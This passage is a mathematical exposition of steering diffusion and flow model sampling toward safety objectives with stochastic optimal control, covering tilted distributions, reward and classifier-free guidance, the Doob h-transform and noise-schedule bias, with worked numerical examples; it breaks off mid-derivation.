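# Inference-time steering of generative models as stochastic optimal control toward safety objectives

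## Diffusion models, reward guidance and safety objectives

Inference-time steering changes what a trained generative model produces by altering its sampling procedure, the computations that turn random numbers into an image, a molecule or a text, while keeping the model's weights fixed. Most of the theory concerns diffusion and flow models, which Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, call the main means of sampling images, video, proteins and molecules, and increasingly language. These models build a sample from noise over many steps, and a small adjustment at any step can change the result. Choosing these adjustments well is a problem of stochastic optimal control, the mathematics of directing a random process toward a goal at the least expected cost. For a safety objective, the adjustments typically come from a classifier that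 detects unwanted content such as nudity or violence.

### From noise to a sample

Let time $t$ run from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished sample). Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, write diffusion and flow models as one stochastic differential equation:

$$dX_t = b\,dt + \sigma\,dB_t.$$

Here $X_t$ is the state at time $t$, for instance all the pixel values of a half-finished image. The drift $b$, which depends on the state and the time, is the predictable part of the motion. $B_t$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random jitter, and $\sigma$, which depends on the time alone, sets its size. The starting state $X_0$ is a draw of standard Gaussian noise. The finished sample is $X_1$, and its distribution $p$ is the base distribution. (If the model takes a prompt, $p$ means the distribution of its outputs for that prompt.)

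The drift comes from training. Take a clean data point $X_1$, mix it with Gaussian noise $Z$ to get $a_tX_1 + c_tZ$, and let the signal share $a_t$ grow from 0 to 1 while the noise share $c_t$ shrinks from 1 to 0. Write $p_t$ for the density of the mixture. Its score is $s(x,t)=\nabla\log p_t(x)$, an arrow at each point $x$ toward nearby places where noisy data are denser. Nobody can compute the score of real images directly, but there is a way round this, which Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, derives as Tweedie's identity:

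$$s(x,t) = \frac{a_t\,\mathbb{E}[X_1\mid X_t=x]-x}{c_t^2}.$$

So knowing the score is equivalent to knowing the average of the clean samples that could have produced a given noisy one. A network can learn the score by regression, with the noisy sample as input and $-Z/c_t$ as the target, because the prediction with the lowest mean squared error is the score.

In the formula of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, the drift is then

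$$b(x,t)=\kappa_t x+\Big(\tfrac{\sigma(t)^2}{2}+\eta_t\Big)s(x,t),$$

with $\kappa_t=\dot a_t/a_t$ and $\eta_t=c_t(\kappa_t c_t-\dot c_t)$, where dots mean time derivatives. This looks worse than it is. With $a_t=t$, $c_t=1-t$ and no jitter, it reduces to $(\mathbb{E}[X_1\mid X_t=x]-x)/(1-t)$: the state heads for the currently predicted clean sample, at the speed that would get it there at time 1. The prediction keeps changing on the way, so the path bends.

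If the score is exact, every noise level $\sigma$ gives the same distribution of $X_t$ at each single time, because the drift contains a term that compensates for the noise. Setting $\sigma=0$ gives the deterministic sampler of a plain flow model. The choice of $\sigma$ still changes the paths, which matters for steering because stochastic optimal control penalizes a change to the drift according to its size relative to the noise.

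A computer runs the equation in steps of length $\Delta$. The basic rule, the Euler–Maruyama step, is

$$X_{t+\Delta}=X_t+b(X_t,t)\,\Delta+\sigma(t)\sqrt{\Delta}\;\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is a fresh standard Gaussian draw. In the example without jitter, a sampler with 50 equal steps moves the state, halfway through, 4% of the way to the current prediction. Each step costs at least one run of the network, and samplers in the safety literature take anywhere from about 50 steps to 1,000.

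### The tilted distribution

Before asking how to push, one needs to say which distribution the pushed sampler ought to produce. The usual answer starts from a reward $r(x)$, a number for each finished output, and a reward strength $\beta\ge 0$, and reweights the base distribution:

$$p^*(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta r(x)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{\beta r(X)}\big].$$

This is the tilted distribution. (Papers disagree about the letter. Some write $\lambda$ for $\beta$, and others divide by a parameter that equals $1/\beta$.)

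Suppose an image model can produce only three outputs for some prompt: an explicit picture, a suggestive one and a harmless one, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. At $\beta=1$ their weights are $0.5$, $0.3e\approx0.82$ and $0.2e^2\approx1.48$. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.79, gives the probabilities.

| Output | Reward | Base ($\beta=0$) | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0 | 50.0% | 17.9% | 0.6% |
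| Suggestive | 1 | 30.0% | 29.2% | 6.9% |
| Harmless | 2 | 20.0% | 52.9% | 92.5% |
| Mean reward | | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.92 |
| KL divergence from base (nats) | | 0 | 0.32 | 1.29 |

The last row measures drift from the base model. The KL divergence of a distribution $q$ from $p$ is the expected log ratio between them,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log\frac{q(X)}{p(X)}\right],$$

in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero only when the two agree, it is not symmetric, and it is infinite if $q$ produces things that $p$ never does. It also limits how much any probability can change: by Pinsker's inequality, no event moves by more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. For 0.32 nats that is 40 percentage points, and the largest shift in the $\beta=1$ column is in fact 33.

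Why this particular reweighting? Because it is the best trade between reward and drift. For any $q$ at all, as Lu shows in one line of algebra,

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*),$$

and the right side is largest when $q=p^*$. In the example with $\beta=1$, the tilted distribution achieves $1.35-0.32=1.03$. Leaving the model alone achieves 0.70, and always producing the harmless picture only 0.39, since that costs 1.61 nats.

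As $\beta$ goes to zero, the tilted distribution returns to the base distribution. As $\beta$ grows without limit, it concentrates on the highest-reward outputs *within the support of the base distribution*. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) states this second limit explicitly. The restriction to the base's support matters for safety because tilting changes how often a model produces an output but cannot supply a safe answer that the base model would never have given.

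### Guidance

A sampler for $p^*$ needs the score of noisy samples from $p^*$. The difficulty, as *Best-of-$N$ Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out, is that the reward applies to the finished sample while the sampler has only a noisy state in hand. Define

$$h_t(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r(X_1)}\mid X_t=x\big],$$

the expected exponentiated reward of whatever the state $x$ will turn into. This is the h-function. Adding noise to the tilted distribution gives the density $p_t(x)h_t(x)/Z$, and taking the gradient of the logarithm splits it in two:

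$$\nabla\log p_t^*(x)=s(x,t)+\nabla\log h_t(x).$$

The second term is the exact form of reward guidance, and the next section shows in what sense it is an optimal control. The sampler adds it to the score and otherwise runs as before. In the drift, the term is multiplied by the same factor as the score, $\sigma^2/2+\eta_t$, which equals $\sigma^2$ at the noise level of the standard diffusion sampler. The term is hard to compute because $h_t$ averages over all possible completions of a noisy state, and practical methods differ mainly in how they approximate that average. Lu notes that for small $\beta$ the term is close to $\beta\,\nabla\mathbb{E}[r(X_1)\mid X_t=x]$, which is $\beta$ times the gradient of the expected reward.

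Classifier guidance is older, and is a special case. To get outputs of class $y$, take $r(x)=\log p(y\mid x)$ and $\beta=1$. Then $p^*$ is the conditional distribution $p(x\mid y)$ by Bayes' rule, and $h_t(x)$ is the probability that a noisy state will end up in the class. One trains a classifier on noisy inputs and replaces the score by

$$s(x,t)+w\,\nabla\log p_t(y\mid x),$$

where $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w=1$, with an exact score and classifier, this is the score of the conditional distribution.

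Classifier-free guidance does without the classifier. A single network learns both the unconditional score $s(x,t)$ and the score $s(x,t\mid y)$ given a label or prompt, and the sampler uses

$$s(x,t)+w\,\big(s(x,t\mid y)-s(x,t)\big).$$

The difference in brackets replaces the classifier's gradient. Many papers write the same rule as $(1+w)\,s(x,t\mid y)-w\,s(x,t)$, so that $w=0$ gives the plain conditional model instead of $w=1$. Mirafzali and Marinescu warn about this offset of one.

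Practitioners usually set $w$ above 1 because outputs then match the condition better. Raising $w$ does not have the same effect as raising the reward strength $\beta$. Suppose the sampler can go from one noisy state to a picture with class probability 0.9 or one with 0.1, with equal chance, while every completion from a second state has class probability 0.5. A noisy classifier gives both states 0.5, so a guidance scale of 2 squares both to 0.25. A reward strength of 2 squares the class probability of each completion and then averages, which gives 0.41 for the first state and 0.25 for the second. Lu concludes that the two methods coincide only at 1. Mirafzali and Marinescu add that for larger $w$ the guided scores are not those of any single distribution with noise added, so the sampler does not produce $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^w$.

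### Safety objectives

A request for "safe outputs" can mean several different target distributions.

The strictest version restricts the base distribution to a safe set $C$, which amounts to a reward of zero inside the set and minus infinity outside. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (Jaiswal and Farooque, 2026) studies the case where $C$ is known only through a yes/no program that runs on finished samples, such as a filter for molecular properties. The guidance term is then $\nabla\log h_t$, where $h_t(x)=\Pr(X_1\in C\mid X_t=x)$ is the probability of ending up safe. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the same kind of target to text, starting from a split of the training data into a large safe part and a small unsafe one. If only the explicit picture in the example counts as unsafe, its probability drops to zero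 and the other two rise to 60% and 40%. Their relative odds stay at 3 to 2 because a hard constraint doesn't distinguish between degrees of safety within $C$.

Often no exact set of safe outputs is available, only a classifier that estimates the probability that an output is safe. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as the model's distribution conditioned on the output being classified as safe. The reward is the log of the classifier's probability, with $\beta=1$, so each output's original probability is multiplied by its probability of being safe, and the results are normalized. If the classifier gives the three pictures 0.02, 0.60 and 0.98, the steered model produces them 2.6%, 46.6% and 50.8% of the time. Unsafe outputs become rare but remain possible; $\beta=2$ would bring the explicit picture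 below 0.1%.

The objective therefore depends on the classifier's exact scores. Na and colleagues caution that their derivation needs a safety function proportional to the true probability of being safe, and that ranking outputs correctly is not enough. In the example, scoring the suggestive picture 0.30 instead of 0.60 would leave the ranking unchanged but reduce the picture's share from 46.6% to 30.4%.

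A graded penalty penalises each output according to how harmful it is, rather than by a safe-or-unsafe verdict, with target $p(x)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}$. With penalties of 2, 1 and 0 for the three pictures, this reproduces the $\beta=1$ column of the table, since adding a constant to the reward does not change the target. A graded penalty suits cases where some unsafe outputs are much worse than others, but its shape needs care. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (Tan, Cai and Asif, 2026) sets $E(x)$ to the log probability that an image contains an unwanted concept. If two images have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001, both are clean for practical purposes, but at $\beta=1$ the formula favours the second by a factor of 100. Using the log probability of being safe as the reward would favour it by about 1%. The paper's sampler avoids this problem by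 applying the correction only when the concept is more likely present than not, but as a result it does not exactly match the stated target.

### Steering, fine-tuning and filtering

Fine-tuning can also train a model's weights so that it samples from the tilted distribution without steering, as Domingo-Enrich and colleagues do. The extra computation happens before deployment, and sampling afterward takes no more than before. Tan and colleagues note that safety fine-tuning needs curated sets of things to forget and to retain, and that it often degrades the quality of other outputs. Steering instead adds computation to each sample, but the objective can still be changed after training. Tan and colleagues' steering method, for example, can forbid a new concept by adding words to a list. Na and colleagues point out that what counts as safe varies between people and cultures, which is awkward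 to build into one set of weights.

*A Mean-Field Framework for Inference-Time Distributional Control of Diffusion Models* (2026) distinguishes steering from fine-tuning by the absence of additional training. That is a little strict. Jaiswal and Farooque train a small network for each constraint but leave the generator frozen, and it makes sense to count this as steering too. The two approaches can also be combined. In *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recommend steering fine-tuned models as well when the reward is accurate.

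Filtering checks outputs without changing the sampler. If a filter discards rejected outputs and draws again until one passes, the results follow exactly the base distribution restricted to the outputs it accepts. This is the same target as a hard safe set, but the discarded draws take extra compute. Tan and colleagues object that filters have high false-positive rates and that carefully optimised prompts get past them. At least the first problem also affects steering whenever the same classifier supplies the reward, because the sampler then moves away from harmless outputs that the classifier mislabels.

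A target and a method for steering toward it do not guarantee safe outputs. They leave open whether the guidance term solves an optimal control problem or is only a plausible heuristic, how far it moves outputs from the base distribution, and how much computation this takes. It is also unclear when the method fails, either because the sampler becomes unstable or because it produces outputs that score as safe but are not.

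## Guided sampling written as an optimal control problem

The guidance term $\nabla\log h_t$, derived from a calculation about scores, also solves the control problem of raising the expected reward of the finished sample while altering the sampler as little as possible. The two descriptions agree only under certain conditions on the sampler's noise and the guidance scale, and common practice often violates these conditions.

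### The problem

Give the sampler an extra drift $\sigma u$:

$$dX_t=(b+\sigma u)\,dt+\sigma\,dB_t.$$

The control $u$ may depend on the current state and the time, and the factor $\sigma$ means that $u$ measures the push in units of the sampler's noise. The task is to choose $u$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\beta r(X_1)-\int_0^1\tfrac12\|u(X_t,t)\|^2\,dt\Big].$$

The expected integral is the control cost, which equals the KL divergence of the steered paths from unsteered paths with the same starting noise. Changing the drift by 1 adds 0.5 to the control cost per unit of time where $\sigma=1$ and 2 where $\sigma=0.5$, so the same change adds less where the sampler is noisier. The control does not affect the starting noise $X_0$, which remains a standard Gaussian draw.

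### The solution

Let the value function $V(x,t)$ be the best achievable result from state $x$ at time $t$: the expected $\beta r(X_1)$ minus the control cost still to come. At the end there is nothing left to decide, so $V(x,1)=\beta r(x)$. Earlier values follow by working backwards. Over a short step $\Delta$ the sampler pays $\tfrac12\|u\|^2\Delta$ and lands in a new state, so

$$V(x,t)=\max_u\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[V(X_{t+\Delta},t+\Delta)\mid X_t=x\big]-\tfrac12\|u\|^2\Delta\Big\}.$$

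Expanding to first order in $\Delta$ and cancelling $V(x,t)$ gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

$$\partial_tV+b\cdot\nabla V+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla^2V+\max_u\Big\{\sigma u\cdot\nabla V-\tfrac12\|u\|^2\Big\}=0.$$

Here $\nabla^2V$ is the sum of the second derivatives. It appears because the squared jitter in each coordinate averages $\sigma^2\Delta$, which is of the same order in $\Delta$ as the other terms.

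The expression in braces is a quadratic in $u$. It peaks at $u^*=\sigma\nabla V$, where it equals $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\|\nabla V\|^2$. That leaves

$$\partial_tV+b\cdot\nabla V+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\big(\nabla^2V+\|\nabla V\|^2\big)=0.$$

The squared gradient makes this equation nonlinear, and solving it on a grid is hopeless when $x$ is an image. But there is a trick. Set $h=e^V$. Then $\nabla h=h\nabla V$ and $\nabla^2h=h(\nabla^2V+\|\nabla V\|^2)$, so multiplying the equation by $h$ absorbs the nonlinear term:

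$$\partial_th+b\cdot\nabla h+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla^2h=0,\qquad h(x,1)=e^{\beta r(x)}.$$

The control has disappeared. What remains is the condition that $h$ stays constant on average along paths of the *unsteered* sampler. Following those paths to the end gives the Feynman–Kac formula,

$$h_t(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r(X_1)}\mid X_t=x\big],$$

with the expectation under the base model. This is the h-function of the previous section. So $V=\log h$, and the optimal control is

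$$u^*(x,t)=\sigma(t)\,\nabla\log h_t(x),$$

which adds $\sigma^2\nabla\log h_t$ to the drift.

The cancellation works because the control enters through the same $\sigma$ as the noise and its cost is quadratic in those units. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues credit the formula for $V$ to Bert Kappen, whose 2005 work on path-integral control computes optimal controls by averaging over uncontrolled paths. They also cite Emanuel Todorov's 2006 work on the corresponding reinforcement learning problem, where an agent is penalised for departing from its default behaviour. (Work that minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward uses $V=-\log h$.) *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control* (Tang, 2024) proves that the recipe gives the optimal control if the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation has a smooth solution that grows no faster than a polynomial and the resulting control satisfies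 some technical conditions. These assumptions are harder to justify for a hard safe set, because $V$ is then minus infinity outside the set at time 1. The function $h$ stays finite because it is a probability.

### The Doob h-transform

The same result has an older form in probability theory, named after Joseph Doob. Take the base sampler's probability of stepping from $x$ to $x'$ and reweight it:

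$$p^*(x'\mid x)=p(x'\mid x)\,\frac{h_{t+\Delta}(x')}{h_t(x)}.$$

The new probabilities still sum to one because $h_t(x)$ is the average of $h_{t+\Delta}(x')$ over base steps. Over a short step, $\log h$ is nearly linear, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function shifts its mean without changing its variance. The mean shifts by $\sigma^2\Delta\,\nabla\log h_t(x)$, which again gives the optimal control. The tutorial by Uehara and colleagues derives classifier guidance similarly.

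Now multiply the reweighted steps along a whole path. Every intermediate $h$ appears once above the line and once below, so they cancel, and the probability of the path changes by the factor

$$\frac{e^{\beta r(X_1)}}{h_0(X_0)}.$$

For any fixed starting point, the denominator is constant, so the steered outputs follow the base distribution from that point, tilted by the reward.

In classifier guidance, an exact noise-aware classifier gives the h-function for the reward $\log p(y\mid x)$ with $\beta=1$. At $w=1$, the guidance term enters the drift with the factor $\sigma^2/2+\eta_t$, while the optimal control has the factor $\sigma^2$. These factors are equal when $\sigma^2=2\eta_t$, the noise level of the standard diffusion sampler, often called DDPM, so guidance with an exact classifier is then the optimal control.

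### A Gaussian example

Let the output be a single number with base distribution $\mathcal{N}(m,s^2)$ and let $r(x)=x$. Completing the square shows that the tilted distribution is $\mathcal{N}(m+\beta s^2,\,s^2)$, so the reward shifts the mean and leaves the variance unchanged.

Use the mixture with $a_t=t$ and $c_t=1-t$, for which $\eta_t=(1-t)/t$, and the standard noise level $\sigma^2=2(1-t)/t$. The noisy state has mean $tm$ and variance $v_t=t^2s^2+(1-t)^2$. Given $X_t=x$, the finished sample is Gaussian with

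$$\text{mean } m+\frac{ts^2}{v_t}(x-tm),\qquad\text{variance }\frac{s^2(1-t)^2}{v_t}.$$

For a Gaussian, $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta X_1}]$ is $\beta$ times the mean plus $\beta^2/2$ times the variance. Only the mean depends on $x$, so

$$\nabla\log h_t(x)=\frac{\beta ts^2}{v_t},\qquad \sigma^2\nabla\log h_t(x)=\frac{2(1-t)\beta s^2}{v_t}.$$

Every state gets the same push, whatever its value, and the spread therefore stays as it was. Let $d_t$ be the gap between the steered and the unsteered mean. The push widens the gap while the base drift, which depends on $x$, also acts on it:

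$$\dot d_t=\Big(\frac1t-\frac{2(1-t)}{t\,v_t}\Big)d_t+\frac{2(1-t)\beta s^2}{v_t}.$$

With $d_0=0$, the solution is $d_t=t\beta s^2$. At time 1 the mean has moved by $\beta s^2$, and the steered sampler produces the tilted distribution exactly.

With $m=0$, $s=1$ and $\beta=2$, the target is $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$. Halfway through, the push is 4, but the mean rises at a rate of only 2 because the base drift offsets the other 2. The total control cost is $\beta^2s^2/2=2$, and the objective is $2\times2-2=2$, compared with zero for an unsteered sampler.

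Using $\beta\nabla r$, evaluated at the noisy state, in place of $\nabla\log h_t$ avoids computing the expectation, but Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) warn in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* that the reward gradient is correct only at the final time. In the example, this substitution applies a push of $\beta$ throughout, even near the start, where the noisy state carries little information about the output and the correct gradient is close to zero. The mean ends at $\beta\pi/2\approx3.14$ instead of 2.

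### When the starting noise matters

The example used a particular noise level, and the answer depends on it. Since steering multiplies the probability of each path by $e^{\beta r(X_1)}/h_0(X_0)$, the distribution of the finished sample is

$$p(x_1)\,e^{\beta r(x_1)}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{h_0(X_0)}\,\Big|\,X_1=x_1\right].$$

If the starting noise and the finished sample are independent, $h_0$ equals $Z$ everywhere and the last factor is just the normalising constant. Otherwise the factor generally varies with $x_1$, so even the exact optimal control does not produce the tilted distribution. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this the initial value function bias.

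The bias exists because the control acts only after the starting noise is drawn, while the tilted distribution also changes how often each starting noise occurs. Suppose there are two equally likely starting noises, and the base model turns the first into a safe picture 10% of the time and the second 90% of the time. If we kept only the base model's safe pictures, 10% of them would come from the first noise. The controlled sampler makes every path safe but still starts from each noise half of the time, so pictures from the first noise are five times too common. Under a hard constraint, the bias therefore distorts the mix of safe outputs but does not produce unsafe ones, provided that every starting noise has some chance of ending safely.

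For a soft reward it weakens the steering. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, give formulas for the finished sample under any noise level when the data are Gaussian. Applied to the linear reward, they put the steered mean at

$$m+\beta s^2(1-\Psi_0),\qquad \Psi_0=\exp\Big(-\int_0^1\frac{\sigma(t)^2}{v_t}\,dt\Big),$$

where $\Psi_0$ is the squared correlation between the starting noise and the output. The table uses $m=0$, $s=1$ and $\beta=2$ again, so the correct mean is 2.

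| Noise level $\sigma$ | Mean with ordinary start | Starting mean needed for the exact tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 2.00 (rounded) | 0.09 |
| $\sqrt{2(1-t)/t}$ | 2 | 0 |

Dandapanthula and Boffi find the same direction of error for a quadratic reward, where the mean moves too little and the variance stays too large.

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues propose tilting the starting distribution as well, which gives the results in the last column of the table. Drawing $X_0$ from a density proportional to $p_0(x)h_0(x)$ cancels the unwanted denominator. At $\sigma=1$, for instance, moving the starting mean to 0.91 raises the final mean by 0.42, which is exactly the shortfall. This is harder for images, because nobody can sample from $p_0h_0$ directly. Tang suggests solving a second control problem that turns a fixed distribution into the required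 starting distribution, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that this requires an auxiliary model just for the noise. Tang also bounds the error caused by a wrong starting distribution. If the control is exact, no event's final probability is off by more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where the divergence is between the starting distribution in use and the correct one. This bound is loose, since at $\sigma=1$ it allows an error of 46 percentage points, while the true maximum is about 17.

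The other remedy removes the dependence itself. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that a sampler of the standard form forgets its starting noise if it uses the *memoryless* schedule

$$\sigma(t)^2=2\eta_t.$$

This schedule is infinite at time 0, which removes all dependence on the starting point, and falls to zero at time 1. DDPM uses this noise level, so a standard stochastic diffusion sampler already meets the condition, though only approximately in practice because it begins at a large but finite noise level. Flow models, and diffusion models run with the deterministic sampler DDIM, do not meet it. Other schedules with enough noise near the start also remove the dependence, but only $\sigma^2=2\eta_t$ keeps the usual relation between the drift and the score after steering. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) notes that with this schedule, the sampler's noisy and finished states have the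 same joint distribution as in the training mixture. The earlier formula $\nabla\log p_t^*=s+\nabla\log h_t$ requires this, since $h_t$ depends on the sampler's noise level through the distribution of $X_1$ given $X_t$.

Language models that generate one token at a time have no starting noise variable. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues suggest that this is probably why a KL penalty became common for fine-tuning language models but not diffusion models.

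### Deterministic samplers

At $\sigma=0$ the added drift $\sigma u$ vanishes for every finite $u$, so the optimal control has no effect and the starting noise alone determines the output. Given that noise, the uncontrolled sampler can follow only one path, and any departure from that path has infinite KL divergence.

One can still steer a deterministic sampler by computing $h_t$ under the stochastic memoryless schedule, adding $\nabla\log h_t$ to the score, and then setting $\sigma=0$ in the sampler's equation. The drift changes by $\eta_t\nabla\log h_t$, half as much as in the memoryless sampler. In the Gaussian example, the change in drift halfway through is 2 instead of 4, and the mean still reaches 2. This is valid guidance toward the tilted distribution, but its justification comes from the control problem for the stochastic sampler.

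Another option is to steer the starting noise. *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models* (2026) does this with path-integral control. The method perturbs the noise at random and moves it toward the perturbations that gave above-average rewards. It needs no gradient of the reward or the generator. The perturbations must keep the noise at its usual variance, because generators perform poorly on noise unlike the noise they were trained on.

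A third option is to change the cost, which changes the solution. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Generalized Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control and FBSDEs*, show that penalising the drift directly, without dividing by the noise, turns the cost of a deterministic flow into a transport distance, which measures how far probability has to travel. *WTF?!* (2026) obtains a transport penalty as the zero-noise limit of a stochastic control cost. This kind of penalty favours replacing an unsafe picture with a *nearby* safe one, whereas tilting favours safe pictures that the base model was likely to produce. Neither is clearly the better way to define closeness to the base model, but a method that uses the transport penalty does not target the tilted distribution.

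### Scaling the guidance term

Even with a memoryless schedule and an exact h-function, the result holds only for $w=1$. To get a stronger effect, one can multiply either the guidance term or the reward, and the previous section's two-state example showed that the results differ:

$$w\,\nabla\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r(X_1)}\mid X_t=x\big]\quad\text{or}\quad \nabla\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{w\beta r(X_1)}\mid X_t=x\big].$$

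Only the right one gives the optimal control for the target $p(x)e^{w\beta r(x)}$. For $w>1$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]\big)^w\le\mathbb{E}\big[e^{w\beta r}\big],$$

with a gap that depends on how much the reward still varies between possible completions. Scaling the guidance term therefore undervalues states whose outcome is still open. Near the end of sampling the outcome is nearly settled and the two options agree.

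A weight inside the exponential is easy to confuse with one in front of the logarithm, even in derivations. *Variational Control for Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Pandey, Sofian and colleagues, 2025) derives classifier guidance from Kappen's formula, but its solution puts the reward's weight in front of the logarithm. In the control problem the paper poses, the weight multiplies the terminal cost, so it belongs inside the exponential.

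The linear Gaussian example hides the difference, since $\nabla\log h_t$ is proportional to $\beta$ there. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, solve a case that exposes it. A label $y$ is drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, and the data point is $y$ plus independent $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ noise. All data together have variance 2, and data with label 0 have variance 1. Up to a constant, the log probability of label 0 is $-x^2/4$. Multiplying this reward by $w$ gives a Gaussian target with variance $2/(w+1)$. Multiplying the guidance term instead gives these variances:

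| $w$ | Intended tilt | Stochastic sampler (DDPM) | Deterministic sampler (DDIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

At $w=1$ both samplers match the intended distribution. For $w>1$ both concentrate too much, and by different amounts even though they use identical scores. For large $w$ the stochastic sampler's variance is about half the intended variance, while the deterministic sampler's variance shrinks exponentially, as $2^{1-w}$.

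The excess arises early in sampling. Let $q$ be the variance of the finished sample given the current state. Both rules pull the state toward zero, but the scaled term pulls $(2+wq)/(2+q)$ times as hard as the correct one. At the start $q=2$, so for $w=3$ the pull is twice as strong as it should be. The ratio falls to 1 as $q$ shrinks to zero, but too late to restore the lost spread.

### Classifier-free guidance

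Classifier-free guidance inherits this problem. With exact networks its scores are those of classifier guidance at the same $w$, so the table applies to it unchanged. Collecting terms, the guided score is

$$\hat s=w\,s(x,t\mid y)+(1-w)\,s(x,t).$$

At each fixed noise level, $\hat s$ is the score of a density proportional to $p_t(x)^{1-w}p_t(x\mid y)^w$. The sampler does not sample from the intended tilt $p(x)^{1-w}p(x\mid y)^w$, because raising densities to a power and then adding noise gives a different density from adding noise first. In Bradley and Nakkiran's example with $w=3$, at the noise level where $a_t^2=c_t^2=\tfrac12$, the noised tilt has variance 0.75 and the density with score $\hat s$ has variance 0.60.

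So what does the sampler do? Bradley and Nakkiran give an exact description for the DDPM sampler, and the algebra is simple. At the memoryless noise level the guided equation is

$$dX_t=(\kappa_tX_t+2\eta_t\hat s)\,dt+\sqrt{2\eta_t}\,dB_t.$$

Split off the deterministic sampler for the plain conditional model:

$$dX_t=\big[\kappa_tX_t+\eta_t\,s(X_t,t\mid y)\big]dt+\big[\eta_t\,\hat s'\,dt+\sqrt{2\eta_t}\,dB_t\big],$$

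$$\hat s'=(2w-1)\,s(x,t\mid y)+(2-2w)\,s(x,t).$$

The first bracket is a predictor, which removes a little noise. The second is a corrector, a step of Langevin dynamics, which is a random walk that drifts along a score and would sample from the corresponding density if it ran long enough at a fixed noise level. The corrector sharpens the sample toward a density with exponent $2w-1$ instead of $w$. At $w=3$ that exponent is 5, but the sample doesn't reach this density because the corrector takes only one small step before the noise level changes. In the example, the sampler ends with a variance of 0.39, between the intended 0.50 and the 0.33 of the exponent-5 density.

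This explains how guidance sharpens the distribution, but it does not give a general formula for the final distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran also ran a predictor-corrector sampler on the image model Stable Diffusion XL, and the images looked similar to those from ordinary classifier-free guidance at the matching scale.

How much the mismatch matters depends on the data. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) notes that a scale above 1 in a deterministic sampler often makes outputs less diverse and oversaturates colours. Mirafzali and Marinescu review analyses of Gaussian mixtures in which the distortions vanish in high dimension if the number of classes grows slowly enough, but persist if it grows exponentially with the dimension. Designers of safety objectives can't assume the distortions will vanish, because the base model's output is not a mixture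 of a few distinct classes.

Classifier-free guidance is optimal in one sense. *CACFG* (2026) proves that a guidance rule built from the conditional and unconditional scores solves a control problem with running rewards, which the sampler collects along the way and not only at the end. The theorem covers a family of such rewards, indexed by a freely chosen schedule. This is weak evidence in favor of the rule, because if many objectives lead to the same kind of rule, we can infer little about the sampler's outputs from knowing that the rule is optimal for one of them. Optimality in this sense also does not make the final distribution the intended tilt.

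It is possible to keep the intended target and change the rule. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance*, take the *conditional* model as the base and use the reward $\log p(x\mid y)-\log p(x)$ with strength $w-1$. The tilted distribution is then $p(x)^{1-w}p(x\mid y)^w$, as intended, and the exact control on top of the conditional model is

$$\sigma\,\nabla\log\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\frac{p(X_1\mid y)}{p(X_1)}\Big)^{w-1}\Big|\;X_t=x,\;y\right].$$

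The expectation is again over everything the current state might become, but in practice Wang and colleagues replace it with a single predicted image. Their method improved image quality on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), fell from 2.27 to 2.04 with 250 sampling steps and from 7.58 to 4.44 with 25. These scores measure resemblance to real photographs, so they don't show how close the sampler comes to the tilted distribution.

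## How far steering moves outputs, and what it costs

The control cost equals the KL divergence of steered paths from unsteered ones, a result stated without proof in the previous section. The short derivation works for any guidance term, good or bad, so one can measure how far a sampler departs from the base model while it runs.

### Cost along the path

Take one Euler–Maruyama step from a state $x$. Without steering, the next state is Gaussian with mean $x+b\Delta$ and variance $\sigma^2\Delta$ in each coordinate. Steering moves the mean by $\sigma u\Delta$ and leaves the variance alone. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with equal variance is the squared gap between their means divided by twice the variance, so the step contributes

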